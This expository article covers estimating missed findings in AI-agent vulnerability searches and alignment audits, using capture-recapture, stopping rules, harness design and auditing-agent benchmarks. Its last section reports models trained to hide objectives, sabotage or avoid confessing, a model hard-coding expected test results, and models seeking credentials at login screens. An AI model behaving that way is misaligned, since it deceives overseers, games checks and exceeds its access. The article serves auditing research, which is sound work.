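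All four harnesses still missed 21 vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues don't say how many of IBM's 35 the other harnesses also found, but their separate totals of 22, 15 and 3 mean it was between 14 and 32. If we treat those three harnesses as a single second search, the two-search formula would estimate a total of 44 to 55 vulnerabilities, with between 1 and 12 missed by both searches. That is well below the true figure of 21. Four of the 21 were in assembly code or a header file that none of the harnesses could process, so neither search could have found them.

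### Estimates from the rate of new finds

With more than two searches, an overseer can estimate the total from how often each bug turned up. Many bugs that appear only once suggest that others have not appeared at all. Chao's formula uses D, the number of different bugs found, f1, the number found exactly once, and f2, the number found exactly twice:

N = D + f1² / (2 × f2)

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies a related formula to crowdtesting, in which companies give software to large groups of outside testers. It treats each batch of reports as a new search. In its worked example, six batches contain 12 different bugs, of which seven appear once and two appear twice. Its formula predicts 24 bugs in total, and Chao's also gives about 24 (12 + 49 / 4).

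Chao's formula allows for some bugs being harder to find than others, and its result is best read as a minimum. Wu and colleagues applied a version designed for repeated runs to Pillow and estimated that the model would eventually report about 302 places. The ten runs had found 80% of those. They stress that 302 does not estimate how many vulnerabilities Pillow has. It excludes everything the rules and the filter left out, and it includes false alarms. In other projects, a later stage of the system, which tries to trigger each bug, rejected 1,099 of the 2,125 findings it assessed.

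An overseer deciding whether another run is worth its cost can use the same counts to estimate how many new places it would report. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next find will be new as the share of all finds so far that were made only once. The ten Pillow runs made 1,343 reports, including repeats, and 55 were of places that no other run reported. About 4% of an eleventh run's reports, or five or six places, should therefore be new.

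Some methods fit a curve to the falling number of new bugs over time and ignore repeats. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) notes that these curves were less accurate than capture-recapture when researchers applied them to inspections.

### When the search adapts

All these forecasts assume that the next search will work like the previous ones, which isn't true of an agent that learns from its own results. The assumption held for the Pillow runs because Wu and colleagues used the same rules, model and code each time.

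Suppose that agents spend a week searching a program's network code and file 200 bug reports, including repeats. Only two bugs were reported exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is that 1% of further reports will be new. Then one agent finds a permission error in the configuration tools and writes a script to look for similar errors. Most of the next reports may well be new. The 1% estimate was reasonable for more searching of the network code, but it did not account for a change in the agents' approach. An adaptive search can therefore look almost finished shortly before it finds a new group of bugs.

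Cooperation can bias the estimate upwards too. Agents that read a shared forum have good reason to avoid bugs that others have already reported. If they do, nearly every bug appears only once, even when few remain unfound, and Chao's formula gives an enormous total. If no bug appears twice, the basic formula divides by zero. The swarm's final list can't supply the repeats the formula needs, because the agent that approved its findings accepted only new ones.

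A steady rate of discovery is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's swarm was still finding new vulnerabilities at about the same rate late in its run. There may have been so many that finding 266 hardly reduced the number left. Alternatively, the agents may have exhausted some directories and moved to others, or improved their tools fast enough to keep pace as the remaining bugs got harder to find. The first explanation implies a much larger total than the others, but the discovery curve alone can't show which is correct.

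One remedy is to run a few separate agents with a fixed prompt, on the same version of the code and without access to the forum. If the main search has already found 30 of the 40 bugs these agents report, its recall is about 75% for the sort of bug they can find. Repeating this with new agents later in the search would show whether that recall was rising. The separate agents may miss the same kinds of bugs as the main search, but their results don't depend on what it has already reported.

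### Conditions for trusting the overlap

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tests capture-recapture on incomplete logs, whose overlap gives an estimate of how many of an agent's actions none of them recorded. This allows a stricter test than bug searches do, because the experimenter can keep a complete record of the actions for comparison.

In the main experiment, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and, for 15 to 45 seconds, shut down the programs that delivered two of the logs. The third source was the system's final state, which doesn't show changes that the agent later undid. The estimate's 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing problems on the laptop that ran the experiment. Counting those as failures reduces the success rate from 97% to 90%.

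The third source was essential. When Theodoro used only the two logs, which had failed at the same time, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. The logs had recorded closely matching sets of actions, so comparing them did not reveal the actions missing from both.

Simulations showed that the method can fail without warning. In one, Theodoro made losses a fifth more likely for actions that the third source could not record. The range then contained the true number in only 19% of trials, compared with about 95% before, yet it was hardly any wider. In another, the logs lost actions in blocks of 12, and the range contained the true number in 56% of trials. Widening the range to allow for such blocks restored this to 95%.

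Theodoro concludes with six conditions that an auditor has to check in the system's design, because the estimate doesn't show when they fail. The second column of this table applies them to bug searches.

| Condition for logs | Counterpart in a bug search |
|---|---|
| No reliable counter of all actions is available | Nobody has a complete list of the bugs |
| The auditor can match records of the same action exactly | Someone has confirmed which reports describe the same bug |
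| At least two logs record each action taken by every route, and neither loses a whole batch at once | At least two searches cover each part of the code and each type of bug |
| One source is of a different kind | One search uses a different method, such as fuzzing |
| That source sees the actions missing from the other logs as well as it sees the rest | The different method finds the bugs that agents miss as easily as those they find |
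| The range allows for losses in blocks | The range allows for agents finding or missing related bugs together |

The ten Pillow scans meet the first condition but not the third or fourth, because every run used the same rules and the same filter. Anthropic's two searches come closer to meeting the conditions in the core directories, although both used the same model.

An audit can also create separate searches by having a model examine the same code from several perspectives, or lenses. *VSAT*, a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima that Theodoro cites, treats each lens as one search and uses the overlap to estimate how complete a security audit of a web application is. Different lenses should reduce the problem of copies that miss the same bugs. But if each lens looks for its own type of flaw, the overlap will be small for that reason alone, and the estimated number of bugs will be too high,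 as in the last row of the table of 200 bugs. A sound comparison needs at least two lenses that could each find the same bug.

The fifth condition is the hardest to meet. A fuzzer is a good second method for finding memory errors, because these errors often crash the program. It rarely detects a missing permission check, because the program keeps running normally. The overlap between an agent's findings and a fuzzer's can therefore help an overseer estimate how many memory errors remain. For permission errors, the second search would have to be able to detect them, as an inspection could if done by someone who knows what each user should be allowed to do.

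## Changing the order during the search and deciding when to stop

If an overseer learns partway through a search that many bugs remain, they can change the ranking as well as extend the search. Some harnesses update the ranking automatically. For example, if agents find three missing permission checks in one directory, the harness moves similar files up the list. A fixed ranking doesn't change in response to findings, so an early mistake lasts until the budget runs out. But a fixed ranking is easier to audit because the list of files below the cut-off stays the same. If the ranking is updated, the harness has to save every version.

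A more serious drawback of updating the ranking is that agents find bugs only where they search, so updates based on those bugs add no information about the code the agents neglect.

### How early finds steer the rest of the search

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this problem in software that tells police where to patrol. Its simplest model has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn of red and black balls represents the software's estimates of crime in each. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and visits A if it was red or B if it was black. If the officer sees a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

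If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and the urn starts with nine red balls and one black, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value that averages 90%. The software therefore never detects that the rates are equal. If one neighbourhood has a higher rate, even 11% against 10%, all patrols eventually go there.

With rates that close, the model's equations imply that the number of B's balls must grow by a factor of about 100 billion before the ratio of black to red balls rises tenfold. With rates of 10% and 20%, it must grow only about a hundredfold. In a search of realistic length, the starting order therefore matters far more than a small difference in the true rates.

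To correct this, Ensign and colleagues propose discounting crimes that patrols discover in places they visit often. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and only 10% of those discovered in B. This has the same effect as the Horvitz-Thompson weights used for random samples.

A harness can apply the same idea by ranking areas by bugs found per task. Suppose it assigns 90 tasks to network code and 10 to configuration tools, and 20% of the tasks in each area find a bug. The totals are 18 and 2, so the network code looks nine times as faulty even though the rates are equal. Ten tasks give only a rough estimate of the rate, however. At a true rate of 20%, all ten would find nothing about 11% of the time, and a harness that then abandoned the configuration tools would get no more results to correct its estimate.

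Bug searches have an advantage over patrols because bugs run out. As agents exhaust a directory, they find new bugs there less often. A harness that ranks directories by recent finds will then send agents elsewhere, but one that ranks them by all past finds may keep sending agents back.

Language models may also be slow to re-check a neglected option when they choose for themselves. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had three models choose repeatedly between two planets that each yielded gold 25% of the time. At the least random setting, the models chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so agents that write out a plan may do better.

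### Cloudflare's harness

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, noticed a similar habit in real searches. Its agents drifted toward types of attack that had already worked, according to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026). The company built a harness that counters this drift. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a version that had searched 128 repositories, or separate code projects, in eight stages:

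- Recon: three agents map the program, its likely attackers and the routes they might take.
- Hunt: each agent looks for one type of attack in one area. It can compile and run code, and it can start another agent to follow a lead outside its own task.
- Validate: an ordinary program checks that the cited files exist, then an agent that can't report bugs of its own tries to disprove the finding.
- Gapfill: an agent creates new tasks for areas and attack types that have had little attention.
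- Dedup: code and agents merge reports that share a cause.
- Trace: agents follow a flaw in shared code into the programs that use it, and create tasks there.
- Feedback: the harness uses failed validations and shallow hunts to rewrite the prompts of waiting tasks.
- Report: a script writes up the results.

Gapfill uses a grid with areas of the code on one axis and types of attack on the other. One cell might pair the login code with injection attacks. The harness keeps sending agents to cells that have had little coverage until a Gapfill pass finds nothing new.

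The harness also repeats any hunt that ends with no findings. When a hunt ends suddenly without results, a component has often crashed. In other cases, an error message from the model's provider arrived as ordinary text, and the harness treated it as a completed task. Repeating empty hunts sends effort to places where agents have found nothing, which is the opposite of what the feedback loop does. But the rule doesn't cover a hunt that reports one minor bug and misses five others.

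Other parts of the system still direct the search according to what has been found. Cloudflare caps the number of tasks per repository so that it can spend more on repositories that are producing bugs. A repository may therefore get little further attention if its first tasks happen to find few bugs. Agents also start new tasks to follow their own leads. These make up about 9% of all tasks, but the share ranges from almost none to about a fifth depending on the model, so switching models can change how much of the search follows earlier discoveries.

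A second system, running on a different model, judges the findings that pass validation. This improves precision, but it can't recover a bug that no hunting agent reported. Hunting with different models could recover some of these bugs, since Cloudflare found that each model finds a different share. However, *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* (Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues) describes a later service for customers that uses only OpenAI models for mapping, hunting and validation.

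That service also sends agents to the code behind web addresses that are busy or were recently attacked. Traffic data come from outside the search, so they don't depend on where agents have already looked. But they can draw agents away from an address with little traffic that an attacker could use.

### What Cloudflare's figures cover

Before building the harness, Cloudflare ran its audit as a set of instructions in a single agent session. One run found about half the bugs that several runs found together, and mostly the simpler ones. Similarly, in the Pillow scans by Wu and colleagues, one scan reported on average 55% of the ten-scan total. Cloudflare gives no such figure for the harness.

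Cloudflare reports that each further pass of the harness costs about half as much as the first, so three passes cost about twice as much as one. It doesn't claim a miss rate, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code. Instead it watches whether new runs keep finding bugs, and they do. When engineers change a prompt, they run it on a repository set aside for testing and see whether the number of covered cells changes. A prompt could look better on this test because it made agents visit more cells, even if they noticed fewer bugs in each.

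Another weakness of the grid is that a model draws part of it and may overlook areas or attack types. Cloudflare supplies about ten types of attack, and the Recon agent adds others to suit the repository. Suppose the grid has 20 areas and 12 types, and agents hunt in all 240 cells, so coverage of the grid is 100%. If the agent missed two areas and one type, the full grid would have 22 × 13 = 286 cells, and true coverage would be 84%. Gapfill can't correct this if it looks only for barely searched cells in the existing grid. An overseer can look for files that belong to no area, and compare the attack types with a standard public catalogue of software flaws, such as the Common Weakness Enumeration.

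A single pass that finds nothing is also weak evidence that the search is complete. If five bugs remain and each pass has an independent 20% chance of finding each one, a pass will find none of them 33% of the time. Two passes in a row will find none 11% of the time.

Cloudflare's *security-audit*, a published set of instructions for other people's agents, addresses some of these problems. The coordinating agent keeps a ledger of cells and updates it after each hunt. Before assigning any hunters, it reserves part of the budget for agents that look for gaps in coverage and agents that check findings. If the budget runs out, it marks the remaining cells as deferred so that they aren't mistaken for clean ones. The instructions also warn against showing hunters earlier bugs as examples, because these can narrow what they look for. In the most thorough mode, agents independently re-examine cells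 that an earlier audit covered.

### What updating gained in the Firefox simulation

The Firefox simulation by Yu and colleagues directly compares updated and fixed rankings. Their tool, HARMLESS, chooses files at random until an inspector finds a vulnerable one. Because 271 of the 28,750 files are vulnerable, this takes about 106 files on average. HARMLESS then trains a simple classifier on the words in the inspected files, uses it to choose the next 100, and retrains it after each batch. Until inspectors have found ten vulnerable files, HARMLESS chooses the files whose classification is least certain, so that the classifier improves quickly. After that, it chooses the files most likely to be vulnerable.

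Yu and colleagues ran the simulation for five groups of vulnerabilities and for all types together. Across these searches, inspectors had to read a median of 10% of the files to find 80% of the vulnerable ones. The medians were 16% to find 90%, 20% to find 95% and 34% to find 99%. The table gives the results for all types together.

| Vulnerable files found | Share of all files read by then | Files read per vulnerable file in this stage |
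|---|---|---|
| First 80% | 9% | about 12 |
| 80% to 90% | 14% | about 53 |
| 90% to 95% | 20% | about 127 |
| 95% to 99% | 34% | about 370 |
| 99% to 100% | 85% | about 5,400 |

Based on the median figures, finding each vulnerable file in the first 80% requires reading about 13 files, slightly more than in the table. Either way, each find between 95% and 99% takes roughly thirty times as much reading as the early ones.

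A fixed ranking did almost as well at first. Reading files in order of how often they had crashed found 80% of the vulnerable ones after 11% of all files, and 85% after 14%. HARMLESS reached the same levels after 9% and 12%. The crash ranking never reached 90% because the other vulnerable files had no recorded crashes, while HARMLESS could score every file. In this test, updating the ranking therefore helped mainly to find the last 15% of vulnerable files.

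The information used to rank the files mattered more than updating the ranking. When the classifier learned from ten measurements, such as length and complexity, instead of words, finding 80% of the vulnerable files required searching 60% of all files, compared with 79% in random order.

All these results come from a simulation on known bugs, in which each verdict came from the data set rather than from someone inspecting the code. Real inspectors would find some unknown bugs, which would change the ranking, and they would also miss some bugs.

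In a separate test by Yu and colleagues, simulated inspectors overlooked half of the vulnerable files, and typical recall fell from 96% to 48%. HARMLESS then sent half of the inspected files to a second reader, choosing those marked clean that the classifier rated most likely to be vulnerable. This raised recall to 71%, compared with 72% when two people read every inspected file. But the simulated misses were random, whereas agents that share a model would probably miss many of the same bugs.

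### How HARMLESS decides when to stop

HARMLESS lets the user choose a target recall, then estimates how many vulnerable files the program contains. After each batch, it does the following:

1. It fits a curve that turns the classifier's score for each unread file into a probability that the file is vulnerable.
2. It goes down the unread files from the highest probability to the lowest, adding the probabilities as it goes. Whenever the sum passes another whole number, it temporarily marks one file as vulnerable.
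3. It refits the curve with these marks included, and repeats the process until the number of marked files stops changing.

The estimated total is the number of vulnerable files found plus the number marked. The search stops when the number found reaches the target share of that total.

For all vulnerability types together, a search with a target of 95% recall stopped at exactly that level after reading 21% of the files. But when Yu and colleagues added crash counts to the words, a search with the same target stopped at 70% recall after reading 8% of the files. Its estimate of the total must have been about 200 vulnerable files or fewer, when there were actually 271.

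This kind of mistake is hard to notice from the search alone, because the estimate depends on the same classifier as the ranking. Vulnerable files that look unlike those already found get low probabilities, so they add little to the estimated total. An elusion test would have had a fair chance of exposing the problem. With about 81 vulnerable files remaining, a random sample of 300 unread files would have had about a 60% chance of including at least one, compared with about 11% if the estimate had been right.

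### Reserving part of the budget for neglected code

An overseer can reserve a fixed share of the budget for random picks from the low-ranked code, though these will usually find fewer bugs than following the ranking. Early in the Firefox simulation, HARMLESS found one vulnerable file for every 12 it chose, while random picks from the whole program would find one for every 106. Using 130 early inspections for random picks would therefore find about one vulnerable file instead of about eleven.

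The random picks are useful mainly as a check on the ranking. They are worth their cost when the ranking is updated using the faults it helped find, or when nobody has tested it. A few hundred are usually enough to expose a very bad ranking. Three hundred picks would be 3% of a search with 10,000 tasks but 60% of one with 500, so in a small search the overseer may prefer to spend the money on reading more of the program.

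*Ballad* (2026) uses a different method to choose among language models for a task. It gives each option a bonus that shrinks as the program tries it more often:

bonus = β × √(log T / n)

Here T is the number of rounds in the budget, n is the number of times the program has tried the option, and β controls the size of the bonus. In a search with 1,000 tasks, an area that had received 4 tasks would get ten times the bonus of one that had received 400. This method would suit a harness that divides its work among a few dozen areas. It would be less practical for thousands of files, because each file needs at least one try before the formula works. Random picks are also better for estimating missed bugs, because the overseer knows each file's chance of selection.

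A second ranking takes little work to produce, and the overseer can check whether it is worth using before spending any of the inspection budget. If two rankings share 950 of their top 1,000 files, the second can add at most 50 new files at that cut-off. If they share only 500, it may be worth giving part of the budget to the files that only the second ranks highly. A ranking based on different information, such as crash reports or recent changes, is more likely to differ usefully than one from another language model that reads the same file names. Measurements such as length and complexity are very easy to compute, but their performance in the Firefox simulation justifies giving them only a small part of the budget.

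A quick look at every file is most useful when the original ranking used only file names or when a cheap model can do the reading. Suppose 9,000 low-ranked files include 90 faulty ones. A quick look costs $0.20 per file and flags 9 of the faulty files and 180 clean ones. A close inspection costs $20 per file and shows whether the file is faulty. The quick looks cost $1,800 and closely inspecting the 189 flagged files costs $3,780, which comes to $620 per faulty file found. Closely inspecting random files would cost an average of $2,000 per faulty file found, because only one in a hundred is faulty.

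The quick look would still miss 81 of the 90, probably including flaws in code that looks routine, such as the missing permission check in libvirt. Only closer inspection would find those. So a quick look can correct a ranking that relied on misleading names, but it can't replace the random picks.

### Setting a stopping rule in advance

An agent's own decision to stop is a poor rule for when to end a search. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) tested agents that turn known flaws into working attacks. When told to continue after they had stopped, the agents achieved more, though the gains diminished. In Momeu and Sen's audits, agents found more bugs when they had a target to meet, which suggests that the same applies to searching for unknown flaws.

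People who run fuzzers have developed more explicit rules for stopping. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme) describes stopping when the estimated chance that the next test will reveal anything new falls below a threshold. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer reaches fewer than 10 new branches of the program in 15 minutes.

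These rules are less reliable when the search learns from its results. A fuzzer's chance of finding a particular error rises as it learns, a problem that Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They designed estimators to allow for this, but *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) still describes adaptive bias as an obstacle to accurate estimates. AI agents can change their methods more drastically than a fuzzer can, so the bias may be worse for them.

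A stopping rule based on cost doesn't require an estimate of the total number of bugs. If an overseer would pay $5,000 for each vulnerability and inspecting a file costs $20, the search should continue as long as it finds at least one vulnerability per 250 files. At the rates in the Firefox simulation, the search would stop between 95% and 99% recall.

The overseer has to measure the rate over enough files, because vulnerable files turn up irregularly. When one file in 127 is vulnerable, as in the stage from 90% to 95%, a run of 250 files will contain no vulnerable ones about 14% of the time. Stopping after the first such run would often end the search too early. Waiting until 1,000 files in a row have yielded fewer than four vulnerable ones is more reliable, because the chance of finding so few is about 5% when the rate is still one in 127.

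A low rate may also mean only that the agents have exhausted one kind of bug or one part of the program. So the rule should require a trial with a different model or bug type, and a check of a random sample of unread files, before the search ends. If either turns up bugs at an acceptable cost, the search should continue there.

Writing down the stopping rule before the search takes almost no effort and is worthwhile even for a small search. Otherwise, whoever runs the search can stop during a period with few or no findings and call it complete. The rule should also state what happens if the money runs out first. In that case, the final report should list the unread files and unsearched types of bug as deferred, as Cloudflare's published instructions require for unfinished cells.

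## Audits of a model's behaviour in which an agent picks the tests

AI agents also search for faults in how other language models behave. A model might agree with users who are wrong, favour one country's interests in policy discussions, or pass programming tests by copying the expected answers into its code. In an alignment audit, an investigator looks for such tendencies, ideally before the developer releases the model. An agent doing the audit chooses which suspicions to pursue and in what order, much as an agent searching code chooses files.

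The search space is harder to define for a model's behaviour than for a program. An overseer can list a program's files, remove the ones the agent opened and sample the rest, but nobody has a list of everything a model might do. Its behaviour can depend on who the user claims to be, which tools it has and what happened twenty messages earlier. Without such a list, the overseer can't calculate coverage or draw a random sample of what the agent left out.

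A single test also provides weaker evidence than reading a file, because a model can respond differently to the same message each time. If a behaviour appears in 10% of suitable conversations, an agent that tries 20 of them has a 12% chance of missing it.

### Anthropic's auditing agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three agents in July 2025. The first, an investigator, played a game devised by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which auditors try to discover a goal that researchers have trained a model to hide. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. Under realistic conditions, it found the goal in 13% of runs. Three of four human teams had found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*.

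Anthropic reports that the agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses, as Tenable found with ordinary coding agents. To counter this, it ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, so if Anthropic pooled more than four, either the investigators shared some wrong hypotheses or the outer loop sometimes overlooked the right answer. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may not apply to other models.

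The second agent searches broadly before going deep, by holding hundreds of conversations at once. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, but with so few behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 35% to 93%. A person has to review the many transcripts it produces that might be worrying. The wide search therefore makes it less likely that a behaviour goes untested, but the reviewer can still miss it.

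The third agent builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher has named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This task is easier than identifying an unknown goal, but the gap between 88% and 13% suggests that much of the difficulty is in deciding what to look for.

### Petri and the scenarios people write

In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a person writes a seed instruction that describes a situation to test. People therefore largely decide which suspected faults to investigate. An auditor model decides how to investigate them as it plays the users and simulates the tools in a conversation with the target model. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception.

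Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seeds. It recommends that people writing more seeds brainstorm widely, draft some, try them on a few models and drop those unlikely to produce a useful result. Older models can help with the trial because they misbehave more readily. Following this advice could tilt the library towards faults that earlier models had, just as tuning a file ranking on known bugs favours places where people have already searched.

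The mix of seeds also affects the scores. If 20 of the 181 seeds give a model an opportunity to deceive a user, and it does so in half of them, it deceives users in 5.5% of all sessions. If 40 seeds offered that opportunity and the model still deceived users in half of them, the figure would be 11%. Anthropic calls the frequency of such seeds "largely arbitrary" and treats the scores mainly as a way to compare models.

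Running a seed doesn't guarantee that the target faced the intended test. When Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, opportunities to misbehave often came later in the conversation, among mundane details. Some models missed or ignored these opportunities, which probably explains why several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. *ANCHOR* (2026) also describes existing auditors that refuse to play malicious users or can't get the target to do harm, and it cautions against relying on their optimistic risk estimates. An overseer should therefore count both the seeds and the sessions in which the target clearly faced the intended test.

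Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. Petri's third version can test a model with its real system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the software that normally surrounds it. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* explains that it also works with Bloom, which generates scenarios from a description of a behaviour, though a person still has to specify that behaviour.

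Anthropic used a similar design on a larger scale to audit Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) describes about 4,100 investigations per model, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. The card lists seven blind spots, including very long sessions, groups of agents, languages other than English and impossible tasks. Anthropic also had an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the assessment with internal discussions. That model's review noted that the list left out some known gaps, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours.

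Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations. If a behaviour appears in one session in 10,000, for example, there is only a 34% chance of seeing it at least once in 4,100 sessions. A well-chosen scenario can make the behaviour much more likely to appear, but someone usually has to suspect the behaviour already to choose that scenario.

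An audit can miss even a very common behaviour if none of its tests include the situation in which that behaviour occurs. While reviewing training exercises, Anthropic noticed that some rewarded models for guessing passwords at login screens. It then built a test with login screens but no passwords, and every production Claude model it tested sought credentials in every task.

### Failing to look and failing to notice

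Measuring what auditors miss requires models with known faults. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 such models by training 14 behaviours into a model in four ways. They also trained the models out of most of their tendency to confess. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

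| Tools available to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri sessions | 30.9% |
| Chat and batches of replies whose opening words a helper model wrote | 51.6% |
| Chat and batches of user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, which broadened the search. When agents had to write such prompts themselves, they did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without the helper, agents never used continuation.

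Many failures occurred because the agent didn't look in the right place. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, and Sheshadri and colleagues write that "the agent cannot identify something it never observes". But when the target model wrote user messages, some of its imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

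In other cases, agents had the evidence and misread it. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents took it for flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool that examined its internal activity pointed to competitive programming, yet agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for hard-coded results.

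The Petri summaries also changed where agents looked. Agents that read them probed the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of those runs used their probes to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for chat alone. But they were better at spotting models that deferred to mistaken users, succeeding 41 times compared with 17 for chat alone. Petri's default seeds mostly concern sabotage, so this result reflects that set of seeds more than the tool.

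When an overseer has planted a behaviour and the agent's report leaves it out, the transcripts can show why. If the behaviour never appeared in them, the agent didn't create the right situation. If it did appear, the agent failed to notice it or to understand it.

The success rates depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and were then trained more strongly not to confess. All these models had narrow, deliberate training, and a behaviour that emerges by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find.

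AuditBench measures recall but not false alarms, since every model has a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses. Anthropic included clean models in a small blind test in January 2026. A person working with an auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage work and two harmless ones, and correctly identified all three saboteurs without flagging either harmless model. The result is reassuring for a basic case, in which the saboteurs were trained to act openly.

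### Which audit methods carry over

Planting behaviours to test an audit works well, much as planting bugs does for code searches, and it has the same weakness. It also needs a strict scoring rule. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), a run succeeded only if the report named the specific preference, such as one for owls. A report that the model "seems biased" counted as a failure. The auditors knew they were looking for a preference, so the test didn't measure whether they would have thought to look for one on their own.

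Repeating an audit also helps here, though changing the method can help far more. In AuditBench, agents using ordinary chat detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, an overseer would need 36 independent runs for a 90% chance of finding it. When agents had the model continue batches of plain text, they found the bias in 15 of 16 runs. Agents that write attacks on other models also tend to repeat themselves. *AutoPI* (2026) cites one system in which two of seven strategies supplied about 80% of the examples the system learned from, and recommends reporting the range of techniques alongside the success rate.

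*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri's auditor improvises the tools, data and users differently each time. Two runs of the same seed can therefore be different tests, so comparing them takes some care. This is also a problem for capture-recapture, because two audits may have no findings in common just because they put the model in different situations.

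An agent's logs show only some of what it failed to test. The AuditBench investigator keeps a list of the behaviours it suspects, so an overseer can see which of them it never tested. The list leaves out any behaviour the agent never suspected. Random sampling could reveal some of these omissions, but it requires an agreed set of scenarios to draw from.

### Building a set to sample from

Suppose a company wants to audit a model that answers customers of an online shop. The overseer lists the features of a conversation that might affect its behaviour:

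| Feature | Examples | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Refund, change of address, complaint | 10 |
| User | Ordinary customer, child, someone posing as a manager | 5 |
| Model's powers | Read records, change records, issue refunds | 4 |
| Length of conversation | 1, 10 or 100 messages | 3 |
| Language | English, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi | 4 |

These make 2,400 combinations. After removing 400 that couldn't occur, the overseer writes a scenario for each of the other 2,000 and freezes the list. The auditing agent then chooses 200 scenarios to test and finds misbehaviour in 30.

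Next, the overseer draws 150 at random from the 1,800 scenarios that the agent skipped and runs each one five times, keeping the tools and data the same. The model misbehaves in six of them, or 4%, which implies about 72 faulty scenarios among the 1,800. The agent's estimated recall is therefore 30 / (30 + 72), or 29%, with a 95% range of 16% to 53%. This estimate is still too high if the agent wrongly cleared some of the scenarios it tested, or if five runs were too few. A fault that appears in 30% of runs will not appear in any of the five about 17% of the time.

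*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use tools. It enumerates valid scenarios in which an agent's actions lead to harm, then measures how fully a set of tests covers them.

The estimate of 29% applies only to the list. The list doesn't include the user's employer, so tests drawn from it can't reveal whether a model treats one company's staff differently. Adding six possible employers would expand the list to 12,000 scenarios, but the same sample size would give about the same precision, because precision depends mainly on sample size. A random sample could still miss a narrow fault. If the fault affected only one employer and one type of request, it would be in about 200 scenarios, and a sample of 150 would include none of them about 8% of the time.

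Real conversations can suggest features that nobody thought to list, and they make the tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an auditor real system prompts, tools and code. Its average score for how closely its sessions resembled real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Real conversations also show how common each situation is. In the shop example, 4% of the skipped scenarios have a fault, but the share of customers affected could be much higher or lower.

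Past conversations can't cover everything a new model will face, particularly if the company plans to give it more powers. The overseer can therefore ask two people to separately list the relevant features, one of them using records of past conversations, and use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many features both missed.
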